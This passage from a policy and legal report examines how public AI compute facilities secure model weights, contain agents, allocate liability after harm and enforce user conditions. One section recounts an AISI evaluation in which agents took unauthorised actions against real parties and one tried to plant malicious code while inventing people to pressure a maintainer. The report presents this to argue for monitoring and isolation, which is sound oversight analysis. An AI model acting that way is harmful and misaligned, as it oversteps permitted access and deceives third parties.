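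Oak Ridge's computing center, which the Energy Department funds for outside scientists, runs projects with protected data, such as medical records, on the same supercomputer as open projects. The protected projects have separate login machines and storage, and the center accepts connections only from addresses it has approved in advance. Both kinds of project use the same processors, but at different times. This costs less than a second supercomputer, which few sponsors can afford, but it is less secure because one flaw in the shared hardware or software could breach the barrier between projects. It is still much better than giving medical records only the protections used for open data.

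A public AI facility could copy Oak Ridge's arrangement and put the few projects that run capable agents into an enclave with no route to the internet. The operator would first have to identify those projects by vetting users.

### Protecting model weights from governments

Irregular and RAND's 2024 study graded security from level 1 to level 5, with level 5 meant to defend against the most capable governments. A task force of engineers and security specialists, with contributors from Anthropic and OpenAI, published a draft standard for level 5 in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

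In their design, the network has no connection to the outside world. The computers that hold the weights sit in a smaller enclave within it, which runs only approved and digitally signed code. A physical limit on outgoing data makes it slow to copy a large model even if every other defence fails. Two people must approve critical operations, and nobody works alone near the machines. The buildings follow some of the government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, including shielding against radio signals that might leak data.

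Nobody has shown that a public AI facility meets this standard, and an ordinary one would have to close to remote users to do so. Even then, it would struggle. Thiergart and colleagues found that current commercial AI chips fall short of their requirements, partly because manufacturers don't try to defend them against someone with physical access. They also doubt that a private organisation can vet its staff well enough without government help. They aim to make the standard achievable by 2028 or 2029.

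The operator's form matters most for security against foreign governments. An agency or a weapons laboratory already has cleared staff, guards and access to secret intelligence about foreign spies, which a university or a new nonprofit would have to borrow or build. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that threats from governments exceed what any one company can handle, and want officials to share classified warnings with AI developers. Some of them disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, but the point about intelligence holds regardless. In 2025 OpenAI's models were installed on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos, so at least one company has trusted a national laboratory with its weights.

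The cheapest way for a public facility to protect the weights of secret models is not to hold them. Researchers can query a model over the internet while the company keeps the weights, but their research then depends on the company's goodwill. A sponsor that wants outsiders to examine the inside of a secret model will need a small closed enclave, preferably at a site that already has staff with security clearances.

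### Who would have stopped the agents?

A real incident at a government body closely resembles the hospital case. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could hack a simulated network. Like the research team in the hypothetical case, it had left the agents' internet access open so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

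In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

The behaviour began on 25 July 2026, and nobody at the institute noticed until 28 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. General security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour.

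Although AISI is an agency, its network limits were no tighter than those of Anthropic, a private company whose agents had reached the internet through a misunderstanding. AISI did have a security team that recognised a strange signal and had the authority to act on it, whereas the operator in the hospital case found out only when the hospital telephoned. The AISI incident is a single case at a body that tests models with their safety filters switched off, so it is weak evidence of how agencies in general would perform.

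Of the four forms, an FFRDC at a weapons laboratory would be the most likely to have stopped the agents, but only if they were running in its classified enclave, which has no internet connection. The research team would probably never have been given access to that enclave. On the laboratory's open machines, the advantage would be limited to the controls that the Energy Department requires and someone actually checks. An agency's cluster would have similar rules if the agency rated it moderate or high. A nonprofit or university under a cooperative agreement would have only the controls that its sponsor demanded or its own engineers thought of, though engineers at a good supercomputer center might well think of the necessary ones.

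An ordinary design would have worked. The machines that run users' jobs should have no direct route to the internet, so that a student cannot connect them. The operator should keep its own copy of common software libraries, which removes the usual reason for wanting a connection. It should also send logs immediately to a separate system that users cannot alter, and set off an alarm when they stop arriving. Allowing access only to approved websites is weaker protection, because much of the misbehavior by the agents at AISI took place on GitHub, a code-sharing site that a team needing software would probably have asked for first.

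These protections need people to build and monitor them. In 2007 Los Alamos spent about $188 million, roughly 7% of its budget, on physical and computer security, including more than 900 people. The same share of NAIRR's $7 million operating award would be about $490,000, enough for two or three engineers, which is too few to cover nights and weekends. The comparison is rough, because Los Alamos guards plutonium and NAIRR's operator doesn't run most of the machines. Still, a sponsor that wants staff watching for misbehaving agents at all hours must pay for it separately or have several facilities share the cost.

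Several universities already share a security center, OmniSOC, which Indiana University runs. It watches their networks around the clock, which they might not be able to afford individually. A sponsor could require every supplier in a program like NAIRR to send its alerts to such a center, whether the supplier is an agency, a laboratory or a university.

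## Who pays when someone is harmed?

Even a cluster with staff watching at all hours will sometimes fail. Suppose the coding agents damage the hospital's computer systems and it loses $50 million: $20 million to rebuild the systems, $25 million in income from cancelled operations, and $5 million in payments to patients whose treatment came too late. The hospital's insurers may pay some of this at first, but they normally take over its right to sue, so insurance doesn't settle who finally bears the loss.

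Whoever runs the cluster, the claim would be for negligence under state law. The hospital must show that the operator owed it a duty of care, broke that duty and caused the loss. The duty is the hardest to show, because American courts don't usually hold one party responsible for another's wrongdoing unless it had some special control over the wrongdoer or handed over a dangerous tool. An operator that lends a professor thousands of processors for autonomous agents, and undertakes to keep the agents isolated, arguably meets both conditions, but no leading case settles the question.

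Many states also refuse damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. If a court treats the scrambled files as damaged property, the hospital can probably claim the income it lost as a result, but otherwise it may recover little. The missing logs will make the whole case harder to prove.

If the hospital gets past these obstacles, what happens next depends on who runs the cluster.

### Suing an agency

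Before the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, people harmed by a federal employee's carelessness could not sue the government and had to persuade Congress to pass a private bill compensating them. The Act made the United States liable roughly as a private person would be under the law of the state where the careless act happened. *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (Contino and Kuersten, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, puts payments under the Act at about $525 million in fiscal year 2022.

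The hospital would first have to present its claim to the agency, which might settle. If it didn't, the hospital could sue in federal court, where a judge would decide the case without a jury. As the Congressional Research Service (2008) explains, the government does not pay punitive damages or interest for the period before judgment, and the hospital could not rely on state rules that impose liability without fault. The civil servants who made the mistake would not be personally liable for ordinary negligence at work.

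A hospital in Canada could not recover damages under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which excludes claims arising in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to injuries suffered abroad even if the mistake happened in the United States. The exclusion matters more for computing than for most federal work, because an AI agent can reach a foreign hospital as easily as a local one.

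The biggest obstacle for an American hospital suing the federal government is the discretionary function exception. Courts ask whether the federal employee had a choice, and whether it was the kind of choice that could involve policy, such as weighing safety against cost. If both are true, the claim fails, even if the employee chose badly and never thought about policy.

In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a child who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that the government had licensed it without first receiving test data that federal rules required. Officials had no discretion to skip that step, so the Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. Contino and Kuersten contrast this with the case of a prisoner stabbed by gang members. He could not use the Act to challenge the decision to house him near them, because federal rules let prison officials judge which inmates to separate.

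An agency that let researchers download software from the internet would almost certainly be protected by the discretionary function exception, because it was weighing security against convenience. An agency that never set up an alarm required by a binding federal standard would be more like the vaccine regulators. But the agency's own security rating of the cluster decides which controls are mandatory, and courts have not settled whether the government's security catalogue is specific enough to remove an agency's discretion over a research cluster. A technician who saw the alarm and ignored it wasn't weighing any policy, so some courts would allow a claim.

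The exception also gives agencies an incentive to write vague rules. If an agency orders its staff to disconnect any agent that reaches the open internet, it exposes the government to lawsuits whenever they fail to, but it probably doesn't if it only tells them to consider disconnecting the agent. A careful agency would write the strict rule anyway, but its lawyers would have a reason to object.

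If the hospital wins, the money comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation, and the agency normally doesn't have to pay it back. The hospital can therefore collect all $50 million without reducing the cluster's budget. That is good for the victim, but it gives the agency little financial reason to be more careful.

### Suing a contractor

The Act does not cover the mistakes of independent contractors. Most courts decide who is a contractor by asking whether the government controls the day-to-day details of the work. Nurse anaesthetists at federal hospitals usually count as government employees because surgeons direct them, while doctors who work there under contract usually don't.

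Funding a programme does not by itself make the federal government liable for harm the programme causes. LSU Law Center's *FTCA Liability* describes a medical programme that the National Institutes of Health fully funded and ultimately controlled. A patient died years after treatment that had allegedly harmed her, and her husband could not sue the United States for her death because the Institutes did not run the programme day to day. An FFRDC's operator, a nonprofit or a private university would very probably also count as independent, under either a contract or a cooperative agreement. The hospital would have to sue the operator. It could also sue the government over federal officials' poor supervision, but how closely to supervise a contractor is usually a discretionary choice.

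Contractors can invoke two special defences. The older one comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A company building dikes in the Missouri River for the government washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had done what it was told.

Another protection for contractors is the government-contractor defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The Court ruled that a maker of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of dangers it knew about. Courts have been less willing to apply the defence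 outside the military, and the federal appeals court for the western states limits it to makers of military equipment.

Neither defence protects a contractor that ignores its instructions. In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), a marketing company had arranged recruiting text messages for the Navy, and some went to people who had not agreed to receive them. The Supreme Court refused to shield the company, which had allegedly broken both federal law and the Navy's instructions.

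The Supreme Court weakened contractors' position twice in its 2025–26 term. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, immigration detainees sued a private detention company that had allegedly made them clean common areas without pay, under threat of solitary confinement, and had paid $1 a day for other work. The company said its government contract authorised these policies, but the trial judge found nothing in the contract that required them. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that *Yearsley* gives contractors a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued, so the company could not appeal the judge's ruling until the case was over. The operator of an AI facility in the same position would have to hand over its records, and perhaps go through a trial, before an appeal court considered whether the government had authorised its conduct, so many operators would settle.

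The other case involved a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. In 2016 he built a bomb on the base using tools he didn't need for his job, walked around unescorted for nearly an hour, and killed five people. The Army mainly blamed Fluor's lax supervision. Winston Hencely, a soldier who was badly injured when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor under South Carolina law, but the lower courts threw out the case because it arose from combat activities.

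In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), six Supreme Court justices revived Hencely's claim against Fluor because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. They did not decide whether Fluor must pay. Justice Thomas used an example from *Boyle* to explain the limit on contractors' special defence. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet both the order and a state's safety rules, so it has no special defence when it leaves out a safety feature.

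The Fluor case is closer to the hospital case than its battlefield setting suggests. The government had screened the bomber and approved him for work, Fluor was supposed to watch him, and nobody did. If the sponsor had required the operator to isolate the agents and it failed to do so, the operator would be in Fluor's position. If the sponsor had given no instructions about the network, the operator would be in the position of the air-conditioner manufacturer. The operator would have a good defence only if the sponsor had lawfully told it to leave the connection open.

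It is unclear whether *Yearsley* protects the recipient of a cooperative agreement. The defence rests on the idea that the contractor was carrying out the government's will, whereas a university with a cooperative agreement carries out its own project with public support.

These rules give operators a reason to ask the sponsor to approve every design choice in writing, because an approved choice is easier to defend in court. That would encourage the transaction-by-transaction supervision that the 2015 commission on the national laboratories wanted to end.

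Justice Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, warned that Fluor would try to blame the military, demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. That is a serious drawback in a war zone, but at a civilian AI facility it would be one of the main benefits of a lawsuit, because the hospital's lawyers could obtain logs and emails that a journalist could not. If a court dismisses the case at the start, the victim gets no money and the public does not get that information.

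### The Energy Department's promise to pay

When the operator of a national laboratory loses in court, the Energy Department usually reimburses it. The contract clause requires the operator to carry whatever insurance the Department demands, and the Department generally reimburses the operator's other liabilities to outsiders. The main exceptions are costs that the law or the contract disallows, losses the operator failed to insure as required, and losses caused by its managers' wilful misconduct, bad faith or failure to exercise prudent business judgment.

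The last exception is weaker for nonprofits. Under the Department's acquisition rule *970.2803-2 Contract clause*, the business judgment test applies to a nonprofit operator only to the extent its contract provides.

The Department would normally reimburse the operator for the hospital's claim even if a system administrator at Oak Ridge had carelessly missed a warning about the agents. If senior managers had known for months that the alarm was broken and refused to pay for a repair, the Department could argue that they had failed to use prudent business judgment. Against a nonprofit, it could make that argument only if the contract included that test.

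A separate and much stronger system covers nuclear accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies were unwilling to enter the nuclear industry with unlimited liability. The Energy Department must indemnify its contractors for nuclear accidents up to a ceiling that Congress set at $10 billion in 2005 and tied to inflation. The indemnity covers anyone who may be liable, and applies even to gross negligence and wilful misconduct. In return, victims of the worst accidents can claim compensation without proving that anyone was at fault.

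Contino and Kuersten cite a case about the Hanford plutonium works in which an appeals court held that the Price-Anderson Act ruled out *Boyle*'s defence. The Department of Energy (2026) rewrote its purchasing rules on extraordinary contractual protections in June, so clause numbers and wording may have changed, but the nuclear indemnity is based on that Act.

The Price-Anderson Act would not help the hospital, because hacking is not a nuclear accident. NSF offers no comparable protection to NAIRR's operator. In its standard award conditions, NSF disclaims liability for accidents and claims arising from the work and advises recipients to insure themselves. Federal cost rules generally stop a recipient from charging an award for losses it could have insured against. If the hospital sued San Diego and won, San Diego could not simply pass the bill to NSF.

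### Public universities and state immunity

A private party generally cannot sue a state in federal court without the state's consent. Since *Franchise Tax Board of California v. Hyatt* (2019), the same has been true in the courts of other states. A public university shares this immunity if it is an "arm of the state".

In the Supreme Court's *Regents of the University of California v. Doe* (1997), a physicist said that the university had agreed to employ him at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and then refused because he could not get a security clearance. The university operated the laboratory for the Energy Department, which had agreed to cover any judgment. An appeals court held that the university had no immunity because California would not lose any money. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that immunity depended on who was legally liable, even if someone else would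 reimburse them. The justices reasoned that California would still be a state if it bought insurance against people tripping on the steps of its Capitol.

The physicist sued for breach of contract, but the Court's reasoning about immunity did not depend on the type of claim, so it would probably apply to the hospital too. An indemnity therefore protects the university but does not necessarily allow the victim to collect the money.

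Some federal contracts leave the victim with even less. The *Code of Federal Regulations* includes a 1984 version of a health department clause for contractors that, as state agencies, are partly immune from liability. Under it, the government accepts no liability to outsiders for injuries or property damage and does not reimburse the contractor for them, and the contractor need not buy insurance. This protects the government's budget, but someone harmed by a university contractor could find that a court will not hear the claim and that neither an insurer nor the federal government will cover the loss.

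In 2026 the Supreme Court made it harder for corporations created by a state to claim its immunity from lawsuits. Buses owned by New Jersey Transit had injured two men in New York and Pennsylvania, and the corporation argued that it was part of the state. All nine justices disagreed, Howe reported in *Supreme Court rules that New Jersey Transit can be sued*. New Jersey Transit could make contracts and borrow money, and the state was not liable for its debts. The governor's power to appoint its board and veto the board's decisions did not change the outcome.

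Ordinary public universities can still qualify as arms of the state. In *Nilsen v. University of Washington* (2026), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the university was one, in a case where people who had lost their jobs over a vaccine mandate brought civil rights claims. The judges gave most weight to the university's legal form. Washington's territorial government had created a university corporation in 1863, but after statehood the legislature set up a new university without making it a corporation, and state law treats it as an agency. It was less clear who would pay a judgment. The university has its own fund for claims, but the state attorney general must approve large payments from it, so the judges treated this factor as neutral.

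The University of California's position is harder to predict. California's constitution places the university under a corporation that can sue and be sued, the feature that counted most heavily against New Jersey Transit. Courts have long treated the university as an arm of the state, and the Supreme Court declined to reconsider that in the Livermore case. The hospital would now have a serious argument that courts should reconsider it, though the university could respond that its position rests on the state constitution. The answer matters for NAIRR because San Diego's supercomputer center belongs to the university.

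A state that is immune from suit in federal court may still have to pay damages, because states allow suits against themselves in their own courts to different degrees. Washington State accepts liability for negligence much as a private employer would. California makes public bodies liable for many of their employees' careless acts, with no general limit on damages, but it protects basic policy decisions.

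Texas limits claims much more strictly. State bodies there are liable for property damage only when it is caused by the use of motor vehicles or motor-driven equipment. They can be liable for some personal injuries caused by tangible property, up to $250,000 per person and $500,000 per incident, but in 1994 the Texas Supreme Court held that information is not tangible property. If the agents had run on machines at the Texas center, the hospital would probably recover nothing from the university, and its patients would also struggle to recover damages.

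British universities have no such immunity. A hospital could sue Bristol or Cambridge for negligence as it would sue a company, and it could sue a government department under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947.

### Nonprofits and their members

A nonprofit has no immunity, but it may not have much money. Suppose one runs the cluster with $10 million of insurance and $3 million of its own. The hospital could win a $50 million judgment and collect only $13 million, which would close the nonprofit and leave the hospital $37 million short. A nonprofit created to run the facility is especially likely to be unable to pay in full, since it spends its income on operations and the government may own the machines.

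Insurance may cover less than the operator expects. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording that lets them exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. A separate cyber policy may cover damage to other people's computers, but an operator has to check that it covers damage by its users' agents as well as by hackers.

Most states have abolished the old rule that nobody could sue a charity for negligence, but some still limit what charities pay. Massachusetts limits most charities' liability to $20,000, before interest and costs, for harm caused by their charitable work. That would cover 0.04% of a $50 million loss. A charity that supplies free computing to researchers there would have a good argument that the limit applies, unless a court saw the service as mainly commercial. If the hospital were in another state, the court would also have to decide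 which state's law to apply.

When universities run a cluster through a joint corporation, the corporation is normally responsible for its own debts. Under New York's nonprofit corporation law, for example, members are not personally liable for the corporation's debts. The hospital could recover money from the universities only if they had promised to pay, had been careless themselves, or had abused the corporate form so badly that a court would disregard it. Courts rarely disregard the corporate form just because a corporation has too little money.

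A corporation formed by a consortium would probably not share its members' immunity, even if they were all public universities, given the ruling against New Jersey Transit. The hospital could sue the corporation almost anywhere with a real connection to the attack, but the corporation might have no money. If the universities worked through a lead university instead, each would normally be responsible for its own mistakes and keep whatever immunity it had. No court appears to have settled how these rules apply to a shared AI cluster.

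When a company is formed to run a laboratory, the Energy Department often requires the company's parent organisations to guarantee its performance. The guarantee is made to the Department, so it doesn't automatically help anyone else. A sponsor of an AI consortium could ask for a broader guarantee that also covers claims by third parties.

### Who ends up with the $50 million bill?

The table covers a case in which the hospital is in the United States, the operator was careless, and a court holds the operator responsible for the whole loss.

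| Operator | Main legal obstacle | Who finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | The exception for discretionary decisions | Taxpayers, through the Judgment Fund; the hospital, if the exception applies |
| Contractor at an Energy Department laboratory | A defence if the government ordered the conduct | Insurers and taxpayers; the operator, if its managers' conduct falls within an exception |
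| Small nonprofit | The same defence; limits for charities in some states | Insurers and the nonprofit until the money runs out, then the hospital |
| Private university | The same as for a nonprofit | The university and its insurers |
| Public university in California | Immunity outside the state's own courts; protection for policy decisions | The university and its insurers |
| Public university in Texas | Immunity for almost all of this loss | The hospital |
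| Corporation formed by universities | The same as for a nonprofit | The same as for a small nonprofit, unless members have promised more |

The hospital would also sue the research team and its university, since a team member opened the connection and the others hid the attack. Suppose a court found the operator 60% responsible and the university 40%. In some states the hospital could collect the full $50 million from either, while in others each would owe only its own share. If the team came from a public university in Texas, the hospital could lose the university's $20 million share even if the operator paid its $30 million.

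Victims are most likely to be compensated when an agency or a national laboratory's operator runs the infrastructure, provided that no defence applies. These organisations are also the least likely to pay for their own mistakes.

### Does indemnity make operators careless?

Contino and Kuersten write that tort law is meant both to compensate the injured and to deter people from causing harm. An indemnity supports compensation but weakens deterrence. An indemnified operator of an AI facility might hire fewer people to watch the logs or accept riskier projects, and the risk could grow even if no single decision were reckless.

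The national laboratories can't prove that indemnities make operators less careful, because nearly all their operators have had similar protection and there is no comparison group without it. Brookhaven's delay over its monitoring wells fits the theory, but it owed a lot to a budget dispute between divisions, and plenty of organisations without indemnities have such disputes.

Supporters of indemnity reply that without it no capable operator would accept the work. A new nonprofit with no assets may accept a risk that a university with an endowment to protect might refuse, so withholding indemnity could leave the sponsor with the operators least able to compensate anyone harmed. Companies can charge more to cover the risk, but then the government still pays for it. After *Hencely*, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence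 contractors were poised to reconsider how they handle risk and pricing.

The reply is convincing for plutonium but much less so for ordinary research computing. Universities have run supercomputers with NSF money for decades without a federal promise to pay third parties' claims. Some are public and have some protection from state immunity, but Carnegie Mellon, which helps run the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, is private. Autonomous agents may change this if insurers start refusing to cover them or charging far more. A sponsor could find out by asking bidders for insurance quotes before offering any indemnity.

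### Ways to share the loss

The simplest compromise is a deductible, an amount that the operator must pay before anyone else does. It works only if the operator pays from money it could otherwise keep, because if the operator can recover the deductible from next year's award, the sponsor ends up paying it. If the annual award were $7 million, a $500,000 deductible would hurt a university without ruining it, but it might close a small nonprofit.

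Many indemnities exclude gross negligence or wilful misconduct. This exclusion keeps some pressure on managers, but it can make victims less likely to be paid when the operator behaved worse. It also gives the hospital's lawyers a reason not to prove how badly the operator behaved. It would be better for the government to pay the victim in every case and then recover money from a grossly negligent operator, up to an amount agreed in advance.

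The hospital's $50 million loss might then break down as follows:

- The operator pays the first $500,000 from its own funds.
- Its insurers pay the next $20 million.
- The government pays the remaining $29.5 million.
- If the operator's managers were grossly negligent, the government recovers up to $5 million from the operator.

Congress set up a similar layered system for commercial rocket launches in 1988. Launch companies had to buy insurance against the largest loss that regulators thought reasonably likely, up to $500 million, and the government could cover claims above that up to a limit. Insurers have a reason to inspect what they insure, so requiring insurance could give a public AI facility an extra inspector. Regulators would find it harder to estimate the largest likely loss for AI, because they have records of many rocket failures but few of escaped AI agents.

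Government payment could also depend on whether the operator kept logs and reported incidents promptly. This condition should change how much the government recovers from the operator, not how much the victim receives. Otherwise, a harmed hospital would lose money because the operator failed to report an incident promptly.

NSF could not offer an open-ended indemnity on its own, because federal law generally bars agencies from promising money that Congress has not provided. A 1958 law lets some agencies indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous work, but only for contracts that support national defence, so it would not fit NAIRR's cooperative agreement. NSF could promise a fixed sum if its spending powers allowed it and it set the money aside. A larger promise would need an act of Congress, which could also require the operator to carry insurance and a public university to waive its immunity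 as a condition of the award.

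## Can the operator enforce safety conditions on users?

Insurance and indemnities only divide the cost of an attack after it has happened. The three conditions that the research team accepted, on network access, logs and reporting, were meant to prevent one. To enforce such conditions, someone has to decide who may apply, review the project, get users to accept the terms, monitor what they do, cut them off if they break the terms, and report them to a body that can punish them further. Any operator can cut off a user, but its legal form affects how much it must explain afterward and what other penalties can be imposed on a user who doesn't mind losing the account.

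### Who gets in

Existing eligibility rules mostly concern employers and nationality. Empire AI, New York's consortium, issued terms in July 2025 that require everyone on a project team to work for a member institution and live in the United States. The executive director can make exceptions for team members other than the project's leader. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), an Energy Department laboratory in Colorado, bars citizens of Cuba, Iran, Syria, Sudan and North Korea from using its supercomputers, according to its *Appropriate Use Policy*. The team in the hospital case would probably have passed both tests.

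The professor in charge of a project usually checks its individual users. ACCESS, which shares NSF-funded supercomputers among researchers across the country, is typical. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires the project's leader to vet every member, make sure they follow the rules, and remove them when they leave. This costs little, and professors know their students better than any operator could. But it relies on professors to report breaches that could make their own projects lose computing time.

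An agency that rejects an applicant must be able to defend the decision in court, because the Administrative Procedure Act applies to refusals as well as to transfers like the one in Wyoming. A contractor can apply the rules, but the government has to settle the policy behind them. Federal law reserves "inherently governmental" functions, such as setting agency policy and running criminal investigations, for federal employees. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines these as functions so closely tied to the public interest that government staff must perform them. ACCESS is run under awards rather than contracts but divides the work similarly, with a funded team managing allocations and NSF approving the policies.

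A private nonprofit can choose its users more freely, within the terms of its award and the civil rights laws that come with federal money. A consortium can too, though its members will expect priority access.

None of this shows whether a project is dangerous, and the NAIRR pilot's early review criteria did not cover that question. The NAIRR Task Force had a better starting point in the Five Safes, a framework for sharing confidential data that covers whether the project, people, setting, data and outputs are safe. Reviewers of computing proposals routinely consider the project and the people, at least in a general way. The question about outputs would have helped most in the hospital case, because somebody would have had to consider what the agents could send out of the cluster.

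### What users agree to

The Energy Department uses a standard agreement for the laboratory facilities that it opens to outside researchers. One version covers NERSC, a large supercomputing center at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the University of California runs for the Department. Under NERSC's *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* (2016), the user's institution signs, takes responsibility for what its people do, and promises to cover the operator and the government for harm caused by its people's negligence, as far as its state's law allows. If the hospital won damages from such an operator, the operator could recover part of them from the research team's university, though a public university in Texas might be able to refuse under state law.

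The agreement prohibits using the machines to design weapons of mass destruction. The Department and the laboratory may inspect every program and file to check that users comply. The operator can end anyone's access if, in its sole judgment, they broke its policies. If the institution objects, it can ask a laboratory ombudsman for help, then try mediation or a non-binding evaluation, and finally sue. The core terms cannot change without the Department's approval, and they still bind users if a new operator takes over.

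Individual users also accept NERSC's own policy, last revised in 2019. It bans using the center's machines to interfere with services "either at NERSC or at other sites", with no exception for accidents. The research team would have broken it as soon as its agents disrupted the hospital.

Other terms fit AI agents less well. ACCESS forbids users to let other people, or automated processes they did not start, use their accounts. This rule would have allowed the team's agents, because the team started them. Users must also report a security breach or misuse of their credentials immediately, but a user could argue that an agent attacking a hospital is neither, because nobody stole a password or breached ACCESS's own systems.

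The NAIRR Pilot asked an early group of projects for short updates after one and three months, and for a three-page final report. Their results had to be open and publishable. These terms are sensible for a research programme, and the updates could easily include a question about incidents.

The closest match to the hospital case is a rule at one university, the University of Arizona. According to its *Agentic AI*, researchers may let an agent run commands on the university's supercomputers if they review and approve its actions. Agents may not submit jobs on their own, start other agents or run unattended, and staff can shut down any that appear likely to cause harm. Such a rule would have kept the hospital safe, but it would have banned the team's whole project.

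In Britain, reviewers consider ethics before the AI Research Resource awards computing time. The universities of Bristol and Cambridge then manage the accounts under their own terms of use, and UKRI can turn down later applications. EuroHPC intends its machines mainly for civilian use, restricts most access to users from participating countries, and asks projects for a final report. Each host adds its own terms, so a user who broke a rule at Jülich might lose the account there and keep one at Cineca unless the two centers shared information. There is no well-known case of either programme withdrawing time because an AI project was unsafe.

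### Who can switch a user off?

An operator can't enforce a condition if it can't see what users do. NERSC tells users to expect no privacy, monitors the content of everything they do on its systems, and may pass what it finds to the police. Public bodies need such notice more than private ones, because the Constitution limits government searches.

Cutting off one user is simple when one organisation runs the machines, but harder at NAIRR, because its operations center does not run the computers. When NSF invited bids, it counted 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners in the pilot. Closing a user's account on the center's website might stop that person from requesting more time, but only the provider could stop an agent already running on its machines.

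ACCESS policy lets the organisations that grant access, the project's leader and the providers each suspend a user. This helps if one of them is slow, but none has a duty to act, and each may assume that another already has. The Task Force wanted a single login for all of NAIRR's open resources, which would at least have let one organisation lock a user out of everything. A better rule would also require each provider to stop a job within, say, 15 minutes of the operations center's request, and let the provider question the request afterwards.

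Operators are often more lenient than their terms suggest. Under NLR's *Inappropriate Use Policy*, staff who find a user abusing the system first explain the problem and help to fix it. After a second incident, they also bring in the user's manager or sponsor. A third leads to a suspension of at least a month, which covers only the project at fault if the user belongs to several. At any stage, staff can stop jobs that are seriously disrupting a shared resource.

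This is a humane way to deal with users who fill up the disks, and it avoids a penalty so harsh that nobody imposes it. It is a poor model for safety, though, because NLR measures severity by the effect on the machine's other users, and agents that attacked a hospital might not affect those users.

NERSC responds more quickly to password sharing, by disabling all of the user's accounts. The project's leader must then explain in writing why it happened and promise that it will not happen again, and NERSC decides whether to restore access. An operator could treat a team whose logs stop arriving the same way, requiring a written explanation before reconnecting it.

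### What the operator owes a suspended user

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking someone's property without due process of law. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a benefit counts as property only if the person has a legitimate claim to it, not just a desire for it. A researcher whose allocation has expired has no such claim to another one, but a researcher halfway through a year's allocation has a stronger case, particularly if the rules say that users lose access only for stated reasons.

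The Administrative Procedure Act may add a second duty. Before an agency withdraws a licence, it must normally give written notice and a chance to comply. The Act's definition of a licence covers many kinds of official permission, so an allocation might qualify. But an agency can skip the warning if the violation was wilful or if public safety requires it to act at once. In either case, it could stop the coding agents first and hear the team's side afterward.

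Public universities also owe due process because they are part of state government. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court required schools to give suspended students notice of the charge and a chance to explain, but let them remove a dangerous student immediately and hold the discussion soon after. A university operator could reasonably treat user accounts the same way, suspending a dangerous one immediately and hearing from the user soon after.

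Private operators usually owe users only what their terms promise. The closest precedent is *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). A private nonprofit that ran New York's public-access television channels suspended two people after they made a film criticising it. They sued under the First Amendment, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the nonprofit was not acting for the government, so the amendment did not bind it. The majority noted that the city did not own the channels, so a user suspended from a government-owned cluster would have a somewhat better argument.

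A nonprofit that Congress created could also lose this freedom. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for First Amendment purposes because Congress had created it by special law to serve public purposes and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

| Operator | What it owes a suspended user | What it can do besides closing the account |
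|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Reasons, and often notice and a chance to respond | End federal awards; bar the person from federal funding |
| Contractor at a national laboratory | Whatever the user agreement promises | Claim against the user's institution; ask the sponsor to act |
| Private nonprofit | Whatever its terms promise | Sue for breach; tell the user's employer or the sponsor |
| Public university | Notice and a hearing if the user has a right to the access | Discipline its own staff and students |
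| Corporation formed by universities | Usually whatever its terms promise | Ask members to discipline their people; suspend a member |

Free speech law limits public operators most when they try to control what researchers publish. In 1991 a federal judge in Washington struck down a clause in a National Institutes of Health contract for research on an artificial heart. The clause, which Stanford had refused to accept, would have required the university to get approval before publishing preliminary findings. A sponsor of AI research would risk the same result if it demanded a veto over papers because they might be hazardous. It would face less legal risk if it regulated conduct, for example by requiring users to isolate their agents, or if it classified the work.

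A sponsor cannot use access to control what researchers say elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive grants for fighting AIDS. A cluster's terms could therefore forbid certain experiments on the cluster, but probably could not require users to endorse the government's AI policy.

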